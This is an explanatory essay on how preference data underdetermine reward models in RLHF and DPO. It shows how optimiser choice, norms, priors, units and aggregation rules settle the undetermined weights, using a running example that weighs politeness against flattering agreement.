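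In the running example, gradient descent preserves the difference between the politeness and agreement weights, while exponentiated gradient descent preserves their ratio. Starting from (1, 0.1, 0.3), gradient descent ends at (2, 0.4, 0.6) and exponentiated gradient descent ends at (2, 0.25, 0.75). Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the maximum L1 margin if it can fit the labels perfectly and its steps are small enough. For squared loss, steepest descent under a norm other than L2 doesn't always end at the solution closest to its starting point in that norm. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example where it fails to do so even with infinitely small steps.

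Most large language models are trained with variants of Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so all parameters move at similar speeds. In the running example, politeness and agreement always have identical gradients, so Adam also preserves their difference, but this depends on the two features being scored on the same scale. If the developer instead scores agreement as 0 or 2 rather than 0 or 1, the second row of D becomes (0, 1, 2). Starting from zero, gradient descent raises the agreement weight twice as fast as the politeness weight and ends at (2, 0.2, 0.4), while Adam raises both equally and ends at (2, 0.33, 0.33). The new null direction is (0, 2, −1), and Adam has moved θ along it even though the preference data contain no evidence about that direction.

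The theory of which solution Adam favours has changed several times. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that when logistic regression can fit every label, Adam approaches the maximum-margin solution under the L∞ norm, which is the size of a vector's largest entry. As before, minimising this norm doesn't determine a single reward in the running example, because (1, 0, 1), (1, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0) all satisfy the constraints with a largest entry of 1.

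The proof leaves out a small constant, ε, that practical versions of Adam add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients have shrunk far below ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, measure how long each stage lasts. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, Adam starts to behave like gradient descent after a number of iterations that grows as the square of log(1/ε), and at that point θ still nearly maximises the L∞ margin. Getting close to the L2 margin takes a number of iterations that grows as a power of 1/ε, so with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, most training runs probably end long before then.

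The norm can also depend on how many examples the optimiser processes at once and on the schedule of step sizes, so a developer can't infer it from the optimiser's name. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam approaches the L2 margin when it processes one example at a time, although it would approach the L∞ margin using all examples at once. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study Adam in deep linear networks. They find that with a constant step size and more than two layers, no single convex measure of size, including any squared norm, describes where Adam ends up. Each run maximises a weighted L2 margin, but the weights depend on the path the run took.

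### Direct preference optimisation

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model itself supplies the reward. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref be the same probability under the reference model, usually the model before this training began. DPO treats

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

as the reward, where β is a positive constant, and minimises the logistic loss on reward differences. Because π equals π_ref at the start, the implicit reward of every answer starts at zero.

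In a simplified model from *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the link to the linear case is exact. The features φ are fixed, and π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(v·φ), where the adjustable weights v start at zero. Each training step then adds a weighted combination of feature differences to v.

If φ contains the three attributes of the running example and β = 1, DPO with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels leads to v = (2, 0.5, 0.5). The labels don't determine the difference between the politeness and agreement weights, so training leaves it at its starting value of zero. The odds between a polite disagreement and a blunt agreement therefore don't change. If the reference model was four times as likely to agree bluntly with the business plan as to disagree politely, the trained model still is. The true parameters would have multiplied the odds of polite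 disagreement by e^1.4, or about 4.1, and made the two replies about equally likely.

In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) extend the maximum-margin result to DPO in a full network. They approximate the reward difference of pair i by Φᵢ·Δθ. Here Δθ is the change in all the network's parameters since the start of training, and Φᵢ is β times the difference between the gradients of log π for the two answers. In their lemma, the direction of Δθ converges to the L2 maximum-margin direction for the vectors Φᵢ.

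The lemma has demanding conditions:

- The gradients Φᵢ stay fixed at their initial values, an approximation known as the neural tangent kernel regime.
- Some Δθ fits every label.
- Training uses gradient descent with infinitely small steps and continues forever.

The first condition is doubtful for a large model that changes substantially during training, and the authors acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to hold throughout. The second is plausible for a network with far more parameters than pairs.

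Sasaki and Sato test a consequence of the lemma. If θ ends up as a sum of support vectors, a small share of pairs should account for most of the accumulated training signal. In two small GPT-2 models trained on 1,000 pairs, the top 10% of pairs accounted for about 11% of the signal after one pass through the data and 40–44% after 1,000 passes. Within three passes, the share rose from about 11% to 52% in Llama-3-8B and 44% in Mistral-7B. These results fit the lemma but are weak evidence for it, because a logistic loss always gives less weight to pairs that the model already predicts well. Sasaki and Sato don't report the angle between the trained update and the maximum-margin direction. Because convergence is logarithmic, three passes are unlikely to bring the two close together.

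In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in a representative Φᵢ were near zero, compared with 4–20% when the same models were trained to imitate the preferred answer. Sasaki and Sato attribute the near-zero entries to text that both answers share, whose contributions cancel in the difference. Under their approximation, a parameter whose entry is near zero for every pair hardly moves from its value in the reference model.

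### Likelihood underdetermination

If each response has its own parameter and the comparisons cover all responses, the DPO loss leaves only one constant free for each prompt, shared by all its responses, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) confirms. This constant doesn't affect the response probabilities, because it cancels when they are normalized.

Real data cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Lowering the log-probabilities of two compared answers by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this problem likelihood underdetermination. Several earlier studies observed that DPO often makes both the preferred and the dispreferred answer less likely.

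Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.30 and all other answers together 0.40. Raters prefer the first answer 73% of the time, and β = 1. DPO then fits the data whenever the first answer is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the second.

| | Preferred answer | Other compared answer | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| A model that minimises the DPO loss | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
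| Another model that minimises it | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.94 |
| The PRO solution with η = 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The third model is almost certain to produce something that no rater has seen, and its DPO loss is as low as the second's.

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to how DPO uses its sample of answers. They show that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible answers, is equivalent to a sum of two terms. One rewards the model for giving more probability to answers that people tend to prefer. The other is a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the model near the reference by comparing every possible pair of answers, which requires no human labels. Ordinary DPO computes both terms from the labelled pairs alone, and on those pairs a shared shift leaves the regulariser unchanged.

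The proposed remedy, PRO, restores an approximation to the full regulariser. It treats all unlabelled answers as one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled answers. This takes almost no extra computation. For pairwise data, one version of PRO amounts to DPO with invented comparisons, in which each labelled answer ties with the hyper response. A parameter η between 0 and 1 sets how much of the weight goes to the labelled answers.

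The invented ties connect the labelled answers to all the others in the comparison graph, which fixes the missing constant. But the ties are an assumption, and they change odds that the data had determined exactly. In the example, the odds between the two labelled answers fall from 2.7 to 2.4. With η = 0.5, they would fall to 1.6.

PRO also leaves some ambiguity, because it determines the total probability of the unlabelled answers but not how that total divides among them. If nobody labelled either reply about the business plan, both belong to the hyper response, and their relative probability still depends on where training starts and how the network generalises.

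The experiments support the narrower claim that the regulariser prevents a drift away from sensible answers. When Guo and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's comparisons with β = 0.1, DPO's answers became much longer and won fewer comparisons judged by another language model, while PRO's stayed steady on both measures. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a different dataset, tuning β separately for each method. PRO scored 29.0% on an instruction-following test and DPO scored 19.2%, but the two methods had similar scores on most of the other tests.

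### Weight decay, early stopping and penalties on the sum

Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. The gradient of the loss can counteract this shrinkage in the row space, but it has no component in the null directions, so the part of the starting value in those directions decays towards zero. With the squared loss, enough training with a small weight decay takes the run that began at (0, 0, 1) close to (2, 0.5, 0.5), as ridge regression would.

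A developer who relies on weight decay to remove the effect of a random start can easily be mistaken, because removing it may take far more training than anyone does. Suppose the step size is 10⁻⁵ and the decay coefficient is 0.1, so that each step multiplies a null component by 1 − 10⁻⁶. After 10,000 steps, 99% of the starting value remains. Halving it would take about 690,000 steps.

Zero is also a questionable target for weight decay. In a newly added last layer, a target of zero means that an undetermined feature has no effect on the reward. But most parameters in a pretrained network encode what the model learned from text, so their natural default is the starting value θ₀. A penalty on |θ − θ₀|² pulls towards that value, and as the penalty shrinks it selects the same solution as unpenalised gradient descent with a squared loss. In the running example with θ₀ = (0, 0, 1), weight decay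 eventually gives a contrast of 0 between politeness and agreement, while the penalty on distance from the start gives −1. The target changes again with Adam. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) notes that AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, is related to minimising the loss under a limit on the largest entry of θ.

Early stopping, or ending training before the loss has converged, has no effect on exact null directions, because θ never moves along them. But it makes weakly identified directions behave almost like null ones, because gradient descent on a squared loss learns a direction with singular value s at a rate proportional to s². The earlier dataset with a third kind of pair, differing by (0, 1, 0.9), determines all three weights but has a singular value of about 0.05. If training starts at (0, 0, 1), the accuracy weight is correct to within 0.0001 at training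 time 10, but the contrast between politeness and agreement is about −0.94, when it should be 1.4. The contrast doesn't come within 0.1 of the correct value until about time 1,200.

Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out data begins to rise, which can be too early. Soudry and colleagues show that when a model fits every training label, this loss rises as θ grows if the maximum-margin solution gets even one held-out example wrong. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the held-out loss of an image classifier they trained rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend monitoring the error rate instead, which for a reward model is the share of held-out choices it predicts wrongly.

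Some penalties act on the rewards themselves. For example, adding a small multiple of (r_A + r_B)² to the loss for each pair pushes the average of the two rewards towards zero. This fixes the prompt constants that comparisons can't determine. If the only pair for a prompt has a reward difference of 1 and the model can express a separate constant for that prompt, the rewards become 0.5 and −0.5. Centring on zero is only a convention, so a prompt with two excellent answers gets the same average reward as a prompt with two terrible ones.

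The penalty may also affect more than the constants. In the running example, polite responses always agree, so the sum of the two rewards in any pair doesn't depend on t, and the starting point still determines t. This changes if we add the pair of polite disagreements from earlier, one accurate and one not. Their rewards are 2 + t and t, and the sum 2 + 2t is zero at t = −1. If the model has no constant to absorb the shift, even a tiny penalty selects (2, −1, 2), which scores polite disagreement 3 below blunt agreement, although no rater expressed that preference.

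### When the features change

Most of these results require fixed features. Soudry and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to a network's last layer if the features stop changing and the labels can then be fitted perfectly. While the earlier layers are still learning, the null directions can change from one step to the next.

Even a simple network can behave differently from the linear model. Suppose an early layer multiplies each attribute by a number wᵢ, and the last layer multiplies the result by the same wᵢ. The reward is still linear in the attributes, with weights θᵢ = wᵢ², but gradient descent now adjusts wᵢ rather than θᵢ. With small steps, θ follows the same path as exponentiated gradient descent. From a start at θ = (1, 0.1, 0.3), it ends at (2, 0.25, 0.75). With the same data, optimiser and starting θ, a single layer ends at (2, 0.4, 0.6). The extra layer moved the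 reward along the null direction, widening the gap in favour of agreement from 0.2 to 0.5.

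## How the choice of norm embeds value judgements

The even split in (2, 0.5, 0.5) comes from measuring size as ordinary distance from zero. Other measures of size divide the credit differently. A broad family of them minimises

(θ − θ₀)ᵀW(θ − θ₀)

over the rewards that fit. Here θ₀ is the reference point, and W is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero distance a positive size. If W is diagonal, each diagonal entry acts as a price for moving one parameter away from its reference value. Plain L2 sets θ₀ to zero and every price to 1.

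Neither θ₀ nor W affects identified functionals. In the running example they determine only t, and t decides whether the user with the business plan gets a polite disagreement or a blunt agreement. With θ₀ = 0 and a diagonal W, setting the derivative to zero gives

t = w_A / (w_P + w_A),

where w_P is the price of politeness and w_A the price of agreement. The cheaper attribute gets more of the credit.

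### What counts as indifference

Setting the reference point θ₀ to zero assumes that raters are indifferent to an attribute until comparisons show otherwise. This matters most for attributes that never vary within a pair. Suppose a developer adds a feature that marks responses revealing someone's private information, but no compared pair differs in it. With a diagonal W, the feature's weight stays at its reference value, whatever its entry in W. If that value is zero, the reward model gives a reply that leaks a home address the same score as it would without the address. Almost nobody is indifferent to such a leak, so zero is a poor guess, and only a different θ₀ can correct it.

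For attributes that do vary, the reference point θ₀ affects how the total weight is divided among them. Suppose the norm counts every weight equally and the developer presumes that politeness is worth 0.5, so that θ₀ = (0, 0.5, 0). The data require the last two weights to add up to 1, and minimising the Euclidean distance from θ₀ splits the remaining 0.5 equally between them, which gives (2, 0.75, 0.25). Presuming instead that agreement is worth −0.5 gives the same solution, because only the component of θ₀ in the null space matters. Developers who never write down a θ₀ still use one, because training starts from some set of initial weights.

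### Which concerns need more evidence

Suppose a developer worries about flattery and chooses a norm that penalizes agreement four times as heavily as politeness. Then t = 4/5, and the solution is (2, 0.8, 0.2). Polite disagreement now scores 0.6 higher than blunt agreement, and the model predicts that about 65% of raters would choose it. The labels haven't changed, so this preference for polite disagreement comes entirely from the developer's worry about flattery.

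When labels are finite, the norm's penalty on a feature also affects how much evidence is needed to learn that feature's weight. Suppose n labels on pairs that differ only in agreement give an estimate z of agreement's weight. Ridge regression with squared error shrinks this estimate to z·n/(n + λw_A), where w_A is the penalty on agreement. If w_A is four times as large, the developer needs four times as many labels to get equally close to z.

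A deployed system has used prices this way. *Birdwatch* (2022) describes Twitter's crowdsourced fact-checking programme, in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The model predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

The first term is a general average, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's own helpfulness. The product f_u·f_n measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The researchers penalised the first three terms five times as heavily as the viewpoint factors (0.15 against 0.03). A note can therefore earn a high helpfulness score only if raters with different viewpoints approve of it. They chose these penalties because they thought showing a bad note would do more harm to the community and to Twitter's reputation than withholding a good one. The penalties had a lot of influence because the median note had only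 four ratings before filtering.

Penalties on the weights can't express every judgement, however. With a reference point of zero, any positive penalties put t between 0 and 1, so they can't produce the true agreement weight of −0.2. *Random lasso* (2011) makes the same criticism of ridge regression, which pulls the weights of highly correlated variables together and so performs poorly when their effects have opposite signs. Its example is egg consumption, where two correlated variables have opposite effects on health.

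### Units act as prices

A developer can unintentionally change how heavily the norm penalizes each attribute. One way is to score agreement as 0 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, the change that made gradient descent and Adam disagree earlier. Scoring it as −1 or +1, a natural choice for an attribute with two opposite sides, changes D in the same way. With either scoring, half the weight on agreement has the same effect, so the squared norm penalizes that effect a quarter as much.

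Plain L2 now selects (2, 0.2, 0.4), the same solution that gradient descent reached, so full agreement is worth 0.8. Blunt agreement scores 0.6 higher than polite disagreement, which reverses the decision of the developer who penalized agreement more heavily. If agreement is scored from 0 to k, it receives k²/(1 + k²) of the credit, or 99% when k = 10.

The features in a network's last layer have scales, even though nobody chooses units for them. If one feature becomes ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, each response's reward stays the same, but the minimum-norm solution for the same comparisons can change.

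### Sharing credit or concentrating it

When agreement is scaled from 0 to 1, every t from 0 to 1 gives an L1 norm of 3, so minimizing the L1 norm doesn't determine t. When agreement is scaled from 0 to 2, giving politeness all the credit adds 1 to the norm, while giving agreement all of it adds only 0.5. The minimum-L1 solution therefore gives politeness a weight of 0 and agreement a weight of 0.5 per unit, so full agreement is worth 1.

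| How size is measured | Politeness | Full agreement | Polite disagreement minus blunt agreement | Raters predicted to choose polite disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, equal prices | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| L2, agreement four times as expensive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 65% |
| L2, agreement scored 0 or 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 35% |
| L1, agreement scored 0 or 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0 | −1 to 1 | 27% to 73% |
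| L1, agreement scored 0 or 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| True parameters | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 80% |

The lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty, shows the same behaviour. *Dual Lasso Selector* (2017) notes that when important variables are highly correlated, the lasso solution is not unique and the method picks one of those variables at random. *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008), a review, reports Zou and Hastie's finding that strictly convex penalties tend to give correlated variables similar weights and that the L1 penalty doesn't. *A Component Lasso* (2013) points out that the elastic net, which adds an L2 penalty to the L1 penalty, gives identical variables equal weights. In the first set of units, the elastic net would settle the tie at t = ½.

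The shape of the norm also controls how strongly differences in penalty affect the split of credit. If the penalty on agreement is 1% higher than the penalty on politeness, L1 gives politeness all the credit, while L2 gives it 50.2%. Exponents between 1 and 2 give intermediate results. If the penalty on agreement is four times as high, raising absolute weights to the power 1.5 gives politeness 94% of the credit, compared with 80% for squaring them.

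Choosing the L1 norm makes sense if you think people care strongly about a few things, and choosing L2 makes sense if you think they care moderately about many. Either view may be reasonable, but when attributes occur together, L1 can assign all of their value to one that merely accompanied what raters wanted, such as flattery in this example.

### The norm as a prior belief

Choosing a quadratic norm is equivalent to choosing a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped distribution that describes beliefs about θ before seeing any labels. If the prior has mean θ₀ and covariance W⁻¹, its log density is −½(θ − θ₀)ᵀW(θ − θ₀) plus a constant. Among the rewards that fit the labels, the smallest is therefore also the most probable. A parameter with a weight of 4 has half the prior standard deviation of one with a weight of 1. *Automatic learning of hydrogen-bond fixes in an AMBER RNA force field* (2022) uses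 this correspondence in a physical model of RNA, where θ₀ is a set of parameters from earlier work. The paper also relates an L1 penalty to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at the reference value.

Under the Bayesian reading, labels can also change the probability that one response is better than another without settling which is better. Suppose the prior treats the weights on politeness and agreement as independent with mean zero, and with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 respectively. Before any labels, polite disagreement has a 50% chance of being better than blunt agreement. Once unlimited labels establish that the weights add up to 1, the politeness weight minus the agreement weight has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.89, so the chance that polite disagreement is better rises to about 75%.

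The labels provide no direct evidence about the contrast. Anyone with this prior could have calculated, before collecting any labels, that the chance would rise to 75% if the sum turned out to be 1, and more labels on the same pairs would leave it there. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, state the general rule that, given the identified part of the parameters, the data never revise the prior for the rest. Overall belief about an unidentified quantity can still change if the prior links it to an identified one. In the example, the unequal standard deviations provide that link, and with equal ones the chance would stay at 50%.

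Florens and Simoni recount Lindley's 1971 remark that non-identification causes Bayesians no real difficulty, because a proper prior, one whose total probability is 1, always yields a well-defined answer. Lindley is right about the calculation, but this offers little reassurance to someone who relies on the 75%, because that figure comes from two standard deviations that can't be checked against the labels.

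A flat prior doesn't avoid the choice. Its total over all values of t is infinite, and the labels never narrow t down, so the posterior isn't a probability distribution. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) shows that, in general, the posterior is a probability distribution only if the prior for the unidentified part, given the identified part, already is one. *Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) describes this problem in a different model, where so-called noninformative priors block the calculation at its first step and a proper prior would allow it.

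A prior can, however, express judgements about how weights are related, which separate penalties on each weight can't. Suppose someone believes that people who value politeness tend to dislike flattery, and gives the two weights a correlation of −0.75 while keeping the same standard deviations. The solution becomes (2, 1.25, −0.25), close to the true weights. The opposite belief would be just as consistent with the labels.

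The correspondence is looser for L1 because the most probable reward can be far from the average one. When agreement ranges from 0 to 2 and both weights have a Laplace prior of scale 1, the most probable value of t is 0, but its average is about 0.32. A developer who reports that politeness is worthless because L1 gave it zero weight is reporting only the most probable weight.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle preferences

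Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't avoid choosing among priors by always preferring the simplest explanation. They consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer what the person values. The observer needs a planner, a rule that turns a reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A planner and a reward are compatible if together they produce the observed behaviour.

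Without restrictions on the planner, every reward is compatible with every behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. So whatever an observer does to try to help the person, some compatible reward makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann then add a preference for simplicity, which they measure by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

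- The person values nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

Some explanations of a person's behaviour need little more than a description of that behaviour, which every compatible explanation has to contain in some form. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

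The last step is an argument rather than a proof. A sensible explanation has to specify when people make mistakes and how large they are, which takes a long program. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If sensible explanations are longer, a preference for short programs favours the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

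Their results require a "reasonable" programming language, since the sensible explanation could have the shortest program in a contrived one. The choice of language, like the choice of units in a norm, changes which explanation counts as small without changing what any explanation predicts.

The same argument applies in full to comparison data if we drop the Bradley–Terry assumption. The planner is now the rule that turns reward differences into choices. Raters pick the accurate response 88% of the time. An accuracy weight of 2 explains this if raters tend to choose the better response, a weight of −2 explains it if they tend to choose the worse one, and a weight of 0 explains it if they pick accurate responses out of habit. The L2 norm is the same for 2 and −2, and smaller for 0. Minimising the norm over all rewards and choice rules together would therefore give a reward of zero for everything.

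The Bradley–Terry model excludes these alternatives by assumption. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann's results apply when an algorithm learns the reward and the behavioural model together from a single stream of data. Most methods fix the behavioural model in advance, which confines the remaining ambiguity to the null directions. Pairs that differ only in politeness would then determine t. The theorem therefore doesn't show that t must still depend on normative assumptions once those pairs have been collected.

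Part of the argument still holds then, because raters may have biases that they wouldn't defend. Suppose that being agreed with adds an amount b to a reply's appeal without making the reply better in the rater's considered view. Pairs that differ only in agreement would identify only the sum of b and the value of agreement. If this sum is −0.2, the value could be −0.2 with no bias, or −0.7 with a bias of 0.5. Including b as a parameter creates a new null direction, which more comparisons of the same kind can't remove. Plain L2 would set both the value and the bias to −0.1.

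To separate a person's preferences from their mistakes, someone has to judge which influences on the person's choices count as mistakes. That judgement need not be arbitrary. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when others are being irrational, and infer that people must share some normative assumptions. A developer could use such shared judgements as long as they state them openly.

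### Beliefs about people and the cost of errors

A statistician might object that a prior is an empirical guess about people, not a value judgement, because believing that raters dislike flattery is different from disliking it oneself. The objection is partly right. If other datasets varied politeness and agreement separately, and the estimated weights had standard deviations of 1 for politeness and 0.5 for agreement, those estimates would support a penalty of 4 on agreement. The developer would still have to assume that those datasets resemble this one, but that is an ordinary scientific assumption that others can test.

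It doesn't cover every way people choose W, however. The Birdwatch team set its penalties by the harm of showing bad notes, and we can't infer from that harm how helpful notes tend to be. Beliefs about which reply is better can also favour a different choice from the one that minimises expected harm. Suppose agreement runs from 0 to 2 and both weights have a standard deviation of 1, so that polite disagreement has only a 37% chance of being the better reply. A developer who thinks wrongly rewarding flattery does three times as much harm as the opposite mistake should still favour polite disagreement, since 3 × 0.37 is greater than 0.63.

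One could build this concern into W by increasing the penalty on agreement. But W would then no longer describe what anyone believes about raters, and a reader who took the resulting weights as estimates of human preferences would be misled. It seems better to use W for beliefs and to account for harms separately when making the decision.

### A norm without units

The arbitrary effect of units has a technical remedy, which is to measure the size of the rewards instead of the size of the parameters. The norm

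E[(θ·φ)²]

is the average squared reward over some collection of responses. Doubling a feature halves its weight and leaves every reward unchanged, so units no longer matter. This is a quadratic norm with W = E[φφᵀ].

The catch is that somebody has to choose the collection. Take responses that are all inaccurate, and suppose that a share p of them are polite and disagree, while a share g are blunt and agree. The part of the norm that depends on t is

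pt² + g(1 − t)²,

and it is smallest at t = g/(p + g). Politeness therefore gets g/(p + g) of the credit. If a language model disagrees politely in 10% of its responses and agrees bluntly in 40%, politeness gets 0.8 and polite disagreement wins. If the frequencies are the other way round, politeness gets 0.2 and blunt agreement wins.

The rarer behaviour gets more credit because a large reward for a rare response adds little to the average. This is unrelated to what raters want. Reinforcement learning also changes how often each behaviour occurs, so the same labels could produce a different reward after each round of training.

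The preference dataset can't supply the frequencies in the running example. Its polite responses always agree, so p and g are both zero. Responses that are both polite and agreeing don't help determine t, because every reward that fits gives them the same total. The collection must include the kinds of response that the comparisons left out. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, which is common in regression, similarly removes the units and also depends on the collection of responses.

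Despite this, the reward-based norm is better for many purposes. A choice of responses is easier to discuss than the scale of a hidden feature, and a developer can defend that choice by pointing to the prompts and responses the system will handle.

### What a developer can disclose

Every method that outputs a single reward has to pick a value of t, even if it picks at random or uses the starting point of training, so minimum-norm solutions shouldn't be singled out for this. It is reasonable to ask developers to state the norm's reference point, units, weights and shape, and to show which decisions change when these choices change.

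Such a check can be reassuring. The data don't identify the difference in reward between an accurate, blunt disagreement and an inaccurate, blunt agreement, which is 1 + t. But with a reference point of zero, t lies between 0 and 1 for any diagonal W, whatever the penalties and units, and also for L1. The accurate reply therefore scores between 1 and 2 higher under all these norms. The choice between polite disagreement and blunt agreement, however, changes as soon as the norm penalizes one attribute less than the other, so someone has to defend the penalties or leave the decision open.

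### Adding up different people

A developer who combines several people's preferences faces further choices, even if the comparisons determine every weight for each person. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that for a single agent, the zero and scale of the reward are only a matter of representation. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) lead to the same behaviour. The paper proposes a standard form in which the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1.

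This standard form is harmless for one person, but for two people it determines how much each counts. Suppose the first person has the true parameters of the running example, (2, 1.2, −0.2), and the second has (4, 0.5, 2.7). The first chooses polite disagreement over blunt agreement 80% of the time, and the second chooses blunt agreement 90% of the time. The table shows the reward for polite disagreement minus the reward for blunt agreement under four ways of scaling each person's rewards. The last three use a scale calculated from the eight possible combinations of attributes.

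| Scaling | First person | Second person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry rewards as estimated | 1.4 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Lowest reward 0, highest 1 | 0.41 | −0.31 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of 1 | 1.20 | −0.91 | 0.14 |
| Average chance of being preferred | 0.23 | −0.22 | 0.01 |

Blunt agreement wins without rescaling, but polite disagreement wins narrowly under each of the other three methods. The second person's rewards are larger overall, which could mean this person cares more about the responses or chooses more consistently. We can't tell which from their choices, because the Bradley–Terry model measures each person's rewards in units of their own inconsistency.

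Developers already use such scalings, often for technical reasons. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) trains a reward model that adapts to each user, and finds that the scale of the rewards varies vastly between users, which makes training harder. Its solution, shown in the last row of the table, is to replace each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data. The result always lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much any one person can influence a pooled score. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly standardises Bradley–Terry scores when training software-engineering agents, but across tasks rather than people. It subtracts the average score in each group of attempts and divides by the group's spread.

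The zero point of each person's reward can also affect the decision, depending on how we combine the rewards. Suppose we want to protect whoever is worse off, so we choose the reply with the higher minimum reward across the two people. Polite disagreement gives them 1.2 and 0.5, and blunt agreement gives them −0.2 and 2.7, so we choose polite disagreement because its minimum is 0.5 rather than −0.2. Now add 3 to all of the first person's rewards, which doesn't change how well they fit the preference data. The minimum for polite disagreement is still 0.5, but the minimum for blunt agreement rises to 2.7, so we choose blunt agreement instead.

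Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this problem is general. Under mild conditions, a way of combining people's rewards gives the same ranking for every reward consistent with the data only if it is a weighted sum plus a constant. They recommend the plain average because unequal weights would need a strong justification. But their model assumes that everyone is equally inconsistent. If consistency varies, the plain average gives more weight to more consistent people, and treating people equally again requires a decision about scale.

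Shirali and colleagues show that when a developer pools anonymous labels, direct preference optimisation ranks a response by how often a random person would prefer it to a random alternative from the dataset, rather than by its average reward. In one of their examples, half the population gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. The method ranks it above the first when the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives in the dataset, but below the first when that share is 4%. The effect persists with unlimited labels, so whoever selects the responses for comparison also influences whose preferences prevail.

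### Whose viewpoint counts as neutral

The fact-checking programme on X, now called Community Notes, shows how penalty weights can make the same kind of decision. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, analyse a simplified version of its model, in which reviewer i rates note j as

q_j + u_i v_j.

Here q_j is the quality of the note, v_j its political leaning and u_i the reviewer's viewpoint. If we subtract γ from every viewpoint and add γv_j to the quality of every note, the ratings stay the same. A reviewer with u = 0 rates notes purely by quality, so γ determines whose viewpoint counts as neutral.

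In their example, a left-leaning note A has a quality of 0.8 and v = −1, while a right-leaning note B has a quality of 0.6 and v = 1. The three reviewers have viewpoints of −0.5, 0 and 2. Moving the neutral point to 1 changes the qualities to −0.2 for A and 1.6 for B without changing any ratings. Any shift above 0.1 puts B first.

L2 penalties determine the shift. Gamba and colleagues prove that, as the penalties shrink, the neutral point approaches a value between the true one and the average reviewer's viewpoint. A heavy penalty on quality moves it towards the true neutral point, while a heavy penalty on viewpoints moves it towards the average reviewer. Suppose there are as many notes as reviewers, viewpoints and leanings both have a standard deviation of 1, and the average reviewer is at 1. Their formula then puts the neutral point at about 0.47 if all penalties are equal, and at about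 0.13 if the penalty on quality is five times the others, as in the original Birdwatch model. The Birdwatch team chose this ratio to keep bad notes off the site, but it also reduces the influence of a lopsided pool of reviewers.

*Improved contact prediction in proteins* (2012) also uses L2 penalties to choose among parameter sets for a protein model, and the ratio of two penalty weights again determines which set is chosen. All the sets describe exactly the same model, and no decision depends on the choice, whereas on Community Notes the chosen quality scores determine which notes the public sees.

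The theorem assumes that every reviewer rates every note, that ratings contain no noise, and that quality is unrelated to leaning. If quality and leaning are related, a heavy penalty on quality no longer puts the estimated neutral point at the true one, but a heavy penalty on viewpoints still puts it at the average reviewer. In simulations with noise and equal penalties, an average viewpoint of 2 gave estimated neutral points of 0.72 and 0.78, close to the predicted 0.80. The researchers haven't tested the prediction on real Community Notes data, where most ratings are missing and the platform filters out some reviewers.

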